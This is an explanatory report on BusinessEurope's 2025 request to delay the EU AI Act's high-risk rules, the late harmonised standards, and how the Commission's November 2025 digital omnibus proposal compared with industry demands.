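# BusinessEurope's 2025 call to pause the EU AI Act and the digital omnibus

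## The AI Act's deadlines and the first calls for delay

In July 2025 BusinessEurope, the confederation of Europe's national employers' federations, asked the EU to delay part of its new AI law. In *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025), it asked for at least 24 more months before the rules for "high-risk" AI systems took effect, and a grace period for a voluntary code for makers of large AI models. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a shorter delay that November, and a version of it became law in summer 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

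BusinessEurope's members are 42 national business federations from 36 countries, some of them outside the EU, according to BusinessEurope's *What we do*. Federations from the EU's six founding states set it up in 1958 under the French name UNICE. It has nearly 50 staff in Brussels. Its Director General since 2013 is Markus Beyrer, who once ran the Federation of Austrian Industries. As a recognised EU "social partner", BusinessEurope represents employers in formal talks at EU level and can negotiate agreements with the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). That status concerns employment and social policy; on digital law, BusinessEurope lobbies the Commission, the Parliament and the Council (where national ministers sit) much as other interest groups do, though few of them can claim to speak for so many companies.

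### The original calendar

Under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024), a company's duties depend on how much harm its AI system could do. The Act bans a few practices and imposes few or no duties for most systems. High-risk systems fall in between, and a company may sell or use them in the EU only if the systems meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

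An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

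Lawmakers staggered the obligations over three years:

- 2 February 2025: the bans
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of GPAI models
- 2 August 2026: requirements for Annex III systems
- 2 August 2027: requirements for Annex I systems

The dispute over delay was mostly about the 2026 and 2027 deadlines, and the main issue was technical documents that did not exist yet.

### What a harmonised standard does

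The Act's requirements are broad. A provider of a high-risk system must, for instance, manage risks and keep the quality of its training data under control, but the detail of how to do this and how to test it belongs in harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes most of the route from request to legal effect:

1. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that names the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write most European standards, for work on ten subjects, among them risk management, datasets, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.
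2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join through their national standards organisations. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
3. Each draft goes out for public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, and then normally to a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC publishes the result.
4. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act. If the two match, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
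5. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers. An authority that thinks the system breaks those requirements has to prove it.

A standard published by CEN-CENELEC may be good engineering advice, but following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act until the Commission cites it.

The Act sets the obligations but does not make standards compulsory. A provider can use its own methods and explain to the authorities why they are good enough. Some governments' later claim that companies *cannot* comply without standards is therefore too strong. Without standards, companies are less certain that they comply, and this costs money. In a 2025 Substack post on the delay, Adam Leon Smith calls the alternative ways of showing compliance more complex and costly, and gives an example from the EU's law on radio equipment.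 Before a harmonised standard covered some of that law's cybersecurity rules, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of assessing their products themselves.

The burden probably falls hardest on small firms. The small-business lobby DIGITAL SME argues in its open letter *Help Europe Lead in AI* that large technology companies can pay compliance teams and lawyers to handle the uncertainty, while small firms must either guess or stop developing. DIGITAL SME wanted the high-risk rules delayed, so it had reason to make the choice sound stark, but large companies do have more resources for compliance.

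### How late the standards were

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and set a deadline of April 2025. On 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the drafting group, told Brandstätter (2024) that the work would probably miss that deadline. The new expectation was the end of 2025, according to *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says*. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC formally reported "significant delays" to the Commission. By April 2025 they were telling Kroet (2025), a Euronews reporter, that the work would run into 2026. A Commission spokesperson then raised the possibility of unspecified "alternative solutions" for companies, according to *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet, 2025).

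On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced its 2023 request with a new one due on 31 August 2025, ten weeks later and well before the date that the drafters had just given the press. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) may have been partly a legal update, since the 2023 request was based on the draft law and the new one matched the adopted text. But it also cites the reported delays as a reason for a new deadline, even though the one it set would have seemed unrealistic to anyone following the committee.

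ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) for June shows how far along the drafts were. Those on quality management and risk management had reached a ballot inside the committee. The ballot on datasets and bias was due in August and the one on conformity assessment by September, while the computer-vision group was planning a working draft for September. The cybersecurity draft was the closest to public enquiry, which the committee hoped to open in July. (The newsletter also lists 11 AI documents that CEN-CENELEC had already published, but most of these were adoptions of international standards, and none was a harmonised standard for the AI Act.)

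The committee said the standards were slow because they were the first of their kind, because consensus among so many interests takes time, and because many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. It gave this explanation in slides that the Council secretariat circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Smith adds that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no settled state of the art. Smith also points out that late standards are common in EU product law, and that the revision of one cement standard had gone on for over a decade.

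In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at public enquiry could skip the formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the aim was to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Within months, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several of them were expected in April 2027 and that the Commission was planning non-binding guidelines for the interim.

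By December 2026 one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed the whole process. CEN-CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as the first standard in support of the Act. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The rest were still in development in October, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The risk-management standard, arguably the most central of them, was in public enquiry in Germany until 11 November 2026, as the listing for DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows.

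On 2 August 2026, when the Annex III rules would have applied under the original calendar, no provider could have claimed a presumption of conformity under any AI Act standard. The complaint about standards was therefore accurate, and lawmakers accepted it. In the preamble to the 2026 amending law, they cited delays in standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements as a reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

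### Where "stop the clock" came from

The Commission could have responded to the late standards by publishing interim guidance, or authorities could have enforced the rules leniently for the first year or so. The idea of moving the legal dates came from another field.

In February 2025 the Commission had proposed to cut back two EU laws that require large companies to look for and report environmental and human-rights harms connected with their business. Rewriting the laws would take a long time, so the Commission put the new dates in a separate short directive, which the Parliament and the Council adopted in April. The directive gave companies that had not yet started reporting two more years and delayed the due-diligence law by one. People in Brussels called postponing the obligations without changing them "stopping the clock". Out-Law News, a legal news service, directly links the Polish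 government's ideas for the AI Act to this precedent.

The sustainability delay was an attractive precedent for anyone who wanted more time, because a law that changes only dates can pass in weeks. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that any change to the AI Act would have to go back through the legislative process, and that substantial revisions would take longer than a change to the enforcement dates. But the sustainability delay was also the first half of a plan to change the rules themselves. A call to stop the clock on the AI Act could therefore mean waiting until the standards were ready or waiting until the law had been made lighter, and the people making the call did not always distinguish between the two.

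### The campaign of June and early July 2025

Poland held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025. At a meeting of ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June, Poland's secretary of state for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, argued for a stop-the-clock mechanism to pause or postpone parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the ministers that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". She also complained that the discussion itself was creating uncertainty and making companies less willing to engage.

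The governments disagreed. Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy minister of industry and trade, wanted a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply. Óscar López, Spain's digital minister, backed simplification but not deregulation, and said the task was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping any. Zenner told Andrews that the Commission itself was "heavily divided".

CCIA Europe, a technology lobby whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, had written to the Commission the day before the ministers met. It was mainly worried about the nearest deadline, 2 August 2025, when the GPAI duties would begin. On 26 June, as heads of government gathered in Brussels, it went further and called for a "bold 'stop-the-clock' intervention". In its *AI Act* (2025) statement, CCIA Europe did not specify a number of months for the pause, which was to last until the missing elements were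 in place.

The case for delaying the GPAI duties differed from the case for delaying the high-risk rules, although the campaign tended to treat them as one. The Commission had never requested harmonised standards for GPAI models (and still had not by October 2026). The missing document was the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that model providers can use to show they meet their duties. It had been due in May and was still unpublished at the start of July. A few more weeks could solve that problem, but not the lack of a risk-management standard for the high-risk rules.

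On 3 July the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, published a letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* puts the number of signatories at nearly 50. The signatories asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and the GPAI duties, as Kroet reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. They wanted the time both for companies to implement the rules reasonably and "for further simplification of the new rules".

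The Commission refused the next day. At a press briefing on 4 July, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," and also ruled out a pause, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But he was referring only to the legal deadlines. He left open a later start for the code of practice, perhaps the end of 2025, and had already told Kroet that enforcement of the GPAI rules would begin only in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. The Commission was also preparing a package to simplify EU digital law, which became the "digital omnibus", and another spokesperson had said of it that "all options remain open".

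The Commission had just refused a delay, but industry groups kept asking for one. On 15 July the Federation of German Industries (BDI), a BusinessEurope member, used its paper *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook* (2025) to ask the Commission to postpone or ease EU digital laws until 36 months after the relevant standards became available. It suggested a stop-the-clock mechanism as one way to do this. BusinessEurope followed on 17 July, when MLex published *EU digital rulebook needs to be simplified, trade association says* (2025), joining a campaign that had been public for six weeks. The Czech deputy minister had already proposed the two-year figure to the Council, and the chief executives had proposed it to von der Leyen.

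## What BusinessEurope asked for in July 2025

BusinessEurope's 17 July paper has a one-page introduction followed by a table of 29 complaints about EU digital law, each with a suggested remedy. Most are about cybersecurity, data and online platforms. Eight mention the AI Act, and the request to delay its high-risk rules is a single bullet point. In the trade press, MLex included the requested two-year extension in its summary the same day, while Stieffatre's *BusinessEurope concerned about consequences of fragmentation of Europe’s digital regulatory framework* covered overlapping laws and conflicting definitions but did not mention a delay.

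### The 24 months

The request is in item 13, labelled "Realistic implementation deadlines" and "Stop-the-clock", which covers several laws. Its last two remedies concern the AI Act. BusinessEurope asked for a "grace period" of unspecified length for the GPAI Code of Practice, and asked the EU to extend the deadlines for Annex I and Annex III systems "by at least 24 months".

A delay of at least two years would have moved the start of the Annex III rules from the original date of August 2026 to August 2028 at the earliest, and the Annex I rules from August 2027 to August 2029. BusinessEurope set no upper limit on the delay, named no event that would end it, and did not explain why companies needed two years. In the same item, it made a narrower request about the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of connected products, asking for 36 extra months only for product categories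 whose standards were not ready in time.

The German federation BDI had used almost the same words two days earlier. Its paper, *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, said the "Implementation Deadlines for Annex I and Annex III" should move by at least 24 months, and BusinessEurope's bullet point has the same phrase, with the same capitalisation. The papers also share the 36-month figure for the Cyber Resilience Act and much of the wording around it. Both organisations probably worked from a common text. BDI's earlier publication date does not show that it wrote that text, because as a member of BusinessEurope it could have seen a draft of BusinessEurope's paper before finishing its own.

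### The guidelines for high-risk systems

In item 13, BusinessEurope gave one argument for delaying the high-risk rules, which was that companies would have too little time to adapt their systems to the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines on high-risk systems were due in February 2026, and the obligations would begin six months later, in August.

This is a reasonable argument for some delay to the Annex III rules. It is much weaker for Annex I systems, whose providers would have had 18 months between the guidelines and the deadline. BusinessEurope asked for the same extension for both, which would have given providers of Annex III systems 30 months after the guidelines and providers of Annex I systems 42 months.

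The argument also seems to depend on the guidelines telling companies how to change their systems. The guidelines were mainly meant to help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. Such help matters a great deal to a company unsure whether it has any duties, but a company that already knows its hiring software is high-risk would learn little from the guidelines about how to test its training data, for instance.

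The Commission missed the February date. On 19 May 2026 it published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with practical examples for companies and the national authorities that will supervise them. The draft deals only with classification, and guidance on the obligations themselves is to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026).

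Under the original calendar, companies would therefore have had a draft for 75 days before the Annex III rules applied. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, ten days before the rules would have applied, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The actual gap would have been much worse than the six-month one BusinessEurope had worried about.

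However, the Commission had itself proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, so by February it had less reason to hurry. It might have finished the guidelines sooner if the August deadline had still looked firm.

### The energy example

Item 3 of the table is the most concrete argument for more time. AI systems used as safety components in running critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network, are high-risk under Annex III, but the EU has no common list of critical infrastructure. A separate directive on the resilience of critical services gave each government until July 2026 to identify the "critical entities" in its country, and the AI Act's obligations would begin in August. BusinessEurope concluded that energy companies would have one month to identify their high-risk AI systems and meet the requirements for them.

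This problem came from poorly matched deadlines in two EU laws, not from late standards or guidelines. The example is still somewhat exaggerated, because the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from that same directive, and a company can apply the definition to its own plants before its government names it. A national grid operator would hardly have needed to wait for the letter, though a mid-sized heating or gas company might not have known whether it was covered.

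BusinessEurope also described systems that would have to be "certified", which suggests an outside examiner. For critical infrastructure, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. That is still a lot of work for one month, but the provider does not have to wait for a testing body.

BusinessEurope asked for a more modest remedy in item 3 than in item 13. In item 3, it wanted an EU-wide list of critical infrastructure and "enough time" for the systems concerned. A one-year delay from the date governments named the critical entities would arguably have met that request.

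### The missing argument about standards

BusinessEurope's bullet points on the AI Act do not mention standards, although other supporters of a delay relied heavily on the lateness of the Act's standards. BusinessEurope did object to late standards in item 13, but for the Cyber Resilience Act. The standards for that law were due in October 2027 and its requirements would apply from 11 December 2027, which, BusinessEurope wrote, "leaves no time" for manufacturers to comply. Its request to stop the clock until standards are adopted was about that law.

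BusinessEurope came closer to the argument in other texts from 2025. On 14 July, three days before the position paper, it and other industry groups published the *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications*. They objected to a plan to let the Commission write technical specifications itself when standards were missing. They listed the "unrealistic setting of applicability dates" among the root causes of delay, and a footnote gives the AI Act as an example. So BusinessEurope had endorsed the view that lawmakers had set the AI Act's dates too early for the standards. But the statement was meant to protect the existing standards system, and the signatories did not ask for new AI Act dates.

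In December, BusinessEurope (2025) returned to the subject in a supplementary paper on the EU's standardisation law. It wrote that standards run late when technical committees have to make what are really legislative decisions, "as seen with the AI Act", and that experts need longer to agree on AI than on traditional physical products. It therefore called for a quality check on the Commission's requests for standards and opposed imposing deadlines on the people who draft them. The Commission also asked, in its questionnaire on the same law, for examples of delayed standards and what they had cost. BusinessEurope cited a series of standards on fire detection in its response, *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision of Regulation (EU)* (2025).

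*Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), BusinessEurope's press release on the Commission's November proposal, welcomes the "flexibility" for the AI Act and does not mention standards either. The Commission also held a call for evidence on the omnibus that autumn. A search found no BusinessEurope reply, though one may exist.

BDI, a BusinessEurope member, wrote in *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* that work on the standards was going much more slowly than planned, and that many companies would put off investing in high-risk AI if the deadlines did not change. It also said governments were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. CCIA's *AI Standards Industry Letter* (2025), dated 27 June and on the letterhead of the Czech industry confederation, another member, calls for postponing parts of the Act until the standards and compliance tools are ready.

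Since its members wrote this, BusinessEurope very likely agreed and was just keeping its bullet point short. But the omission still changed what it was asking for. BDI wanted transition periods linked to the availability of standards, while BusinessEurope's 24-month extension had no such link, so companies would have kept all of it even if CEN and CENELEC had finished every standard in 2026.

### A grace period for a voluntary code

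The Commission published the GPAI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, a week before BusinessEurope's paper and 23 days before the duties for model providers began. The Code has three chapters. Providers document how they built a model and give information to regulators and to companies that build on it under the first chapter, and adopt a policy on complying with EU copyright law under the second. The third, on safety and security, is by far the longest and applies only to providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

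Under one commitment in the third chapter, for example, a provider must decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who gives independent assurance that it is done properly. The provider must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the arrangement in its safety framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which its publications office issued in October 2026, is devoted to interpreting this commitment and includes a checklist.

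The Code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are compulsory, and a provider that does not sign has to show in another way that it meets them. A grace period would have given signatories more time to prepare. In July 2025 a company had about three weeks to read the final text, decide whether to sign and, if it did, start reorganising. A signatory that was not ready by 2 August risked breaking commitments it had just made.

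BusinessEurope did not state this reasoning or any other. Item 13 mentions the Code only among the remedies, not in the complaints. Nor did BusinessEurope mention that the Act already had a kind of grace period for model providers. The Commission could not enforce their duties, by fines or otherwise, until 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market when the duties began had until August 2027 to comply. A further grace period could have formally assured signatories that nobody would hold their conduct in the first months against them, but it is hard to see what else it would have added.

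The request was also close to the later start for the Code that officials had already suggested in early July. BusinessEurope left the legal duties on schedule, whereas BDI's paper proposed moving the GPAI rules themselves to August 2027. BDI was partly concerned about companies that adapt someone else's model for their own use. It expected many European firms to be in that position and complained that the division of duties between them and the original provider was unclear.

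By December, BusinessEurope had a harsher view of the Code. It wrote in its supplementary paper that the outcome "can be seen as a failure" and warned the Commission not to use the process as a model elsewhere. Its main complaint was that participants had too little time to comment on drafts. They had 13 days for the first, in November 2024. The comment period for the second ran across the winter holidays, and the one for the third lasted less than three weeks.

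This complaint and industry groups' complaints in early summer that the Code was late can both be right if the original timetable was too short. BusinessEurope thought the timetable for the standards was also too short.

### Changes to the rules themselves

The chief executives who wrote to von der Leyen on 3 July wanted a pause partly to give the EU time to simplify the rules. BusinessEurope did not give that reason for the 24-month delay it requested, but elsewhere in the same table it asked for changes that would outlast any delay. In the introduction, it also urged policymakers not to neglect "necessary structural fixes" in favour of small adjustments.

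The change with the largest potential effect, in item 3, concerns radio equipment, which includes most products with a wireless connection. Under the AI Act, a product covered by Annex I, or an AI safety component of one, is high-risk only if the product law also requires an outside body to assess it. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, manufacturers can often avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. BusinessEurope concluded that an AI product that follows those standards is not high-risk. The Commission considered the product high-risk whether or not the manufacturer follows the standards, and BusinessEurope wanted the Commission to drop this interpretation before it became a precedent for other products. BDI made a similar complaint in a footnote.

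A literal reading of the Act supports BusinessEurope, since a manufacturer that may assess its own product is not "required" to go to anyone else. But under this reading, two identical products could fall into different categories because one manufacturer had followed a radio standard and the other had not, even if the standard did not mention AI. The first manufacturer would then be exempt from the AI Act's requirements on risk management and human oversight, whereas a delay would only have postponed them.

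Item 10 is about algorithms at work, an issue on which BusinessEurope represents employers against the trade unions. Software that assigns tasks to people who work through an app can fall under the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and the Platform Work Directive, which protects such workers. BusinessEurope objected that companies would have to assess and document the same system several times. It asked for a single risk assessment to satisfy all three laws and for joint guidance from the authorities.

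That would mainly save paperwork. But BusinessEurope also wanted to limit the directive's bans on processing certain kinds of data about workers, and in item 24 it asked the EU to remove platforms' duty to give workers and their representatives the data protection impact assessment. Both proposals would weaken workers' protections under the directive, not under the AI Act.

Item 29 is much narrower. Providers of high-risk systems have to monitor them after sale according to a plan, and the Act requires the Commission to issue a template for it. BusinessEurope wanted to revise the article so that companies could design their own plans. This request is slightly at odds with its complaint in item 13 that guidance would come too late, because a template is a form of guidance, though a rigid one. BDI, by contrast, asked the Commission for more templates, for the technical documentation of high-risk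 systems.

The remaining AI Act requests are mostly housekeeping:

- **Item 4:** let companies use a digital product passport in place of the paper declaration that a product complies with EU law.
- **Item 5:** align definitions across laws, such as that of a "substantial modification", which differs between the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the law on machinery.
- **Item 7:** remove transparency duties that appear in both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
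- **Item 9:** propose no new rules on "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, because the AI Act and four other laws already cover them.

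## The Commission's November 2025 proposal compared with the demands

### From refusal to proposal

When the Commission rejected a pause in early July 2025, two official deadlines were still ahead. National governments had until 2 August to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC had until 31 August to deliver the standards. Many governments missed the first deadline and the standards bodies missed the second, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the November proposal. The Commission had probably expected the standards to be late, but less than a year now remained before the Annex III rules were due to apply.

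The missing authorities were a separate problem because some high-risk systems need an assessment by an outside body, and a government cannot approve such bodies until it has set up the authority responsible for them. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* quotes Hanane Taidi, who heads the trade association for the assessment bodies, as saying that without these national structures "the system cannot fully function".

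On 16 September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped much of the Commission's agenda, called for a pause in the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". Kroet and Genovese report in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* that he had few complaints about the parts already in force, saying that the bans had caused no major complications and that the codes of practice had helped to clarify responsibilities. He therefore did not object to the GPAI Code, for which BusinessEurope wanted a grace period. On the high-risk rules he arguably went further than BusinessEurope, because his pause had no set length and would end only after an assessment of whether the rules were a good idea.

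Denmark took over the Council presidency from Poland in July. In a discussion note dated 23 September, it asked the other governments whether the late standards could justify a pause, and they disagreed, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. Denmark itself favoured one. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said of companies on 10 October. The Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported a pause, according to Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, while the Commission still showed little interest in reopening the question. The Commission published its proposal less than six weeks later.

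Stieffatre also describes a round table that the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, held with officials in September. Some governments there wanted to suspend the high-risk obligations, but only temporarily. The group warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause gave governments a reason to put off naming their authorities. The Commission then cited the missing authorities as one reason for the delay.

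The Commission's call for evidence on the whole digital package ran from 16 September to 14 October and drew 513 responses. Commission staff found that the most frequent concern was the timeline for the high-risk rules, especially among businesses and public authorities, while NGOs and some standards bodies did not want the work to slow down. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), dated 14 October, EAIF, a group of AI start-ups and small firms, wrote that the standards were unlikely to be ready.

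The staff paper probably overstates how many companies were asking for a delay. It reports that 77.5% of companies developing AI had named the timeline as their main challenge in an earlier consultation, held from April to June. But the answer they chose appears to have been a lack of "standards, guidance documents, or other tools", which could include companies that wanted only better guidance. Small firms in particular may have wanted better guidance. In a separate panel of 106 of them, 30% had trouble working out whether the Act applied to them and which rules to follow, while 18% had trouble getting standards, guidance or other tools. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a research briefing for the European Parliament, reports that small and medium-sized firms that answered the call for evidence asked for support and simpler compliance rather than legal changes.

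The heads of government added general pressure on 23 October by asking the Commission to propose "ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital law.

### How the delay would have worked

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November. The legal text is in Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), a file from Estonia's Government Office. The Commission did not simply move the high-risk rules to new dates. It proposed a trigger, with latest dates in case the trigger came too late:

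1. The Commission decides that companies have enough support to comply. The support may include harmonised standards, technical specifications that the Commission writes itself, or guidelines.
2. The rules for Annex III systems apply six months after that decision, and the rules for Annex I systems twelve months after it.
3. Whatever happens, the Annex III rules apply by 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules by 2 August 2028.

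If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the support was ready, the Annex III rules would have applied from 1 September 2027, 13 months after their original date, and the Annex I rules from 1 March 2028, seven months after theirs. Both dates fall before the latest possible dates, so the Commission's confirmation would have determined when the rules applied.

The rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 December 2027 at the latest, even if the standards had never arrived. Any confirmation after 2 June 2027 would therefore have left providers with less than six months to use the new standards. Confirmation on 1 October 2027, for example, would have left them with two months.

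The European Commission's news article on the day, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), made this sound more generous than it was. It said companies would have to apply the rules only once the standards and tools were in place, and that this gave them "up to 16 months to comply". The 16 months were the longest the Annex III rules could be postponed, not time to prepare after the standards arrived. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Digital Package*, correctly gives the maximum postponement as 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I.

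The trigger also gave the Commission considerable discretion. Because guidelines could count as support, it could in principle have started the six-month period before CEN and CENELEC had finished the main standards. A company planning its compliance work would have known the latest possible date but might have learned the actual date only six months in advance.

BusinessEurope's one stated argument for a delay was that six months between the guidelines and the obligations was too short. On paper, the Commission's proposal did little to address that complaint, since it would give providers of Annex III systems six months after the Commission's confirmation, and possibly less. Providers might have had longer in practice if the guidelines had come out well before the confirmation. The proposal did more for the energy companies in BusinessEurope's other example, which could get more than 16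 months, instead of one, after governments named the critical entities.

A delay also has a lasting effect on some products, because companies get more time to bring them to market before the high-risk rules apply. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market on that date, until the provider significantly changes their design. The Commission wanted to clarify that a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the date can go on selling the same type and model. Under the latest dates, a company that first sold a CV-sorting system in November 2027 could therefore have kept selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements.

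### Savings and the missing impact assessment

The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, Niestadt reports. The new high-risk timeline would save between €68 million and €204 million. More than half of the total, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI well enough, a change BusinessEurope had not asked for in July.

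The figure for the delay is the least certain part of the estimate. The Commission's proposal gives a slightly different total, €297.2 to €433.2 million, and the €136 million difference between those two figures is exactly the difference between the low and high figures for the delay. It is hard to see how a postponement could save that much every year, since the rules would apply by August 2028 at the latest. The saving makes more sense if it comes from companies having standards to follow when they meet the requirements, instead of working out their own methods and perhaps redoing the work later.

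The Commission had limited evidence that standards would lower costs. In late September it surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. A fifth of those who answered the question expected their costs to be at least 80% higher without standards or similar tools, and about a quarter expected an increase of 20 to 50%. The respondents were volunteers estimating the effect of rules that did not yet apply. According to the staff paper, no reliable calculations of companies' compliance costs exist.

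The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, in which it normally compares the effects of different options. Such an assessment might have tested these numbers. The Commission argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". The staff paper was meant to give lawmakers the reasoning and estimates instead.

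The second argument is weak, at least for the delay. The Commission could have compared fixed dates with a trigger, a 12-month postponement with a 24-month one, or either postponement with better guidance alone. Stakeholders and governments had proposed several of these options. Niestadt notes that the Commission's guidelines call for an impact assessment when it has a choice between policy options, and that Parliament had urged the Commission in September to prepare one for every legislative proposal.

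### What BusinessEurope got

The proposal met some of the requests in BusinessEurope's July paper and ignored others:

| BusinessEurope's request, July 2025 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Delay the Annex III rules by at least 24 months, to August 2028 or later | Delay of at most 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| Delay the Annex I rules by at least 24 months, to August 2029 or later | Delay of at most 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
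| Grace period for the GPAI Code of Practice | None |
| No compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale | Template dropped, with guidance from the Commission instead |
| A narrower reading of when AI in radio equipment is high-risk | No change |

On its central request, BusinessEurope got at most two thirds of the time it wanted for Annex III systems and half for Annex I systems, so manufacturers fared worse in this comparison. The Commission said keeping separate dates for the two kinds of system was consistent with the original calendar, but it narrowed the gap between those dates from twelve months to eight.

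The proposal came closest to BusinessEurope's demands on the monitoring template. BusinessEurope had wanted companies to develop plans that "fit their organizational structure", and the Commission proposed to give up its power to impose a template so that providers could have a system "tailored to their organisation". The Commission did not take up the GPAI grace period, but it did propose to give up its power to make a GPAI code of practice generally valid throughout the EU. Model providers' legal duties would not have changed.

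The proposal did not change the rules on radio equipment, but this was not quite a refusal, because BusinessEurope had asked the Commission to interpret the existing law differently, which does not need an amendment, and the Commission promised guidelines on the high-risk classification. It also promised guidance on two smaller subjects from BusinessEurope's table, the meaning of "substantial modification" and the overlap between the AI Act and data protection law.

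BusinessEurope welcomed the package the same day. Its Director General, Markus Beyrer, said the package met "legitimate and long-standing demands" from European business owners and was "about democratic responsiveness, not about yielding to external pressure". He wanted the measures "strengthened and fully implemented" and a constant stream of similar measures in the coming months. The statement does not mention the 24 months or specify how lawmakers should strengthen the delay.

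Beyrer did not say whose pressure he meant, but it was most likely that of the United States, since President Trump had recently threatened tariffs on countries with laws aimed at American technology companies. The claim of democratic responsiveness is generous, because NGOs, trade unions and many citizens had used the same call for evidence to warn the Commission against lowering the Act's protections.

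### Evidence of lobbying influence

*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, makes the fullest case that lobbyists shaped the proposal. The two groups, which campaign against corporate influence on politics, compared each change in the digital omnibus with texts from technology companies and their associations. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts eight major changes in that analysis, seven of which closely match the positions of large technology companies and their lobbies.

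In their analysis of the delay, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote three submissions to the Commission's call for evidence. CCIA, a technology association, wanted the AI Act delayed until at least 12 months after guidance, codes of practice or standards became available. DigitalEurope, another technology association, wanted the same period after harmonised standards for the high-risk rules became available. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act so that lawmakers could reform it. The analysis does not name BusinessEurope.

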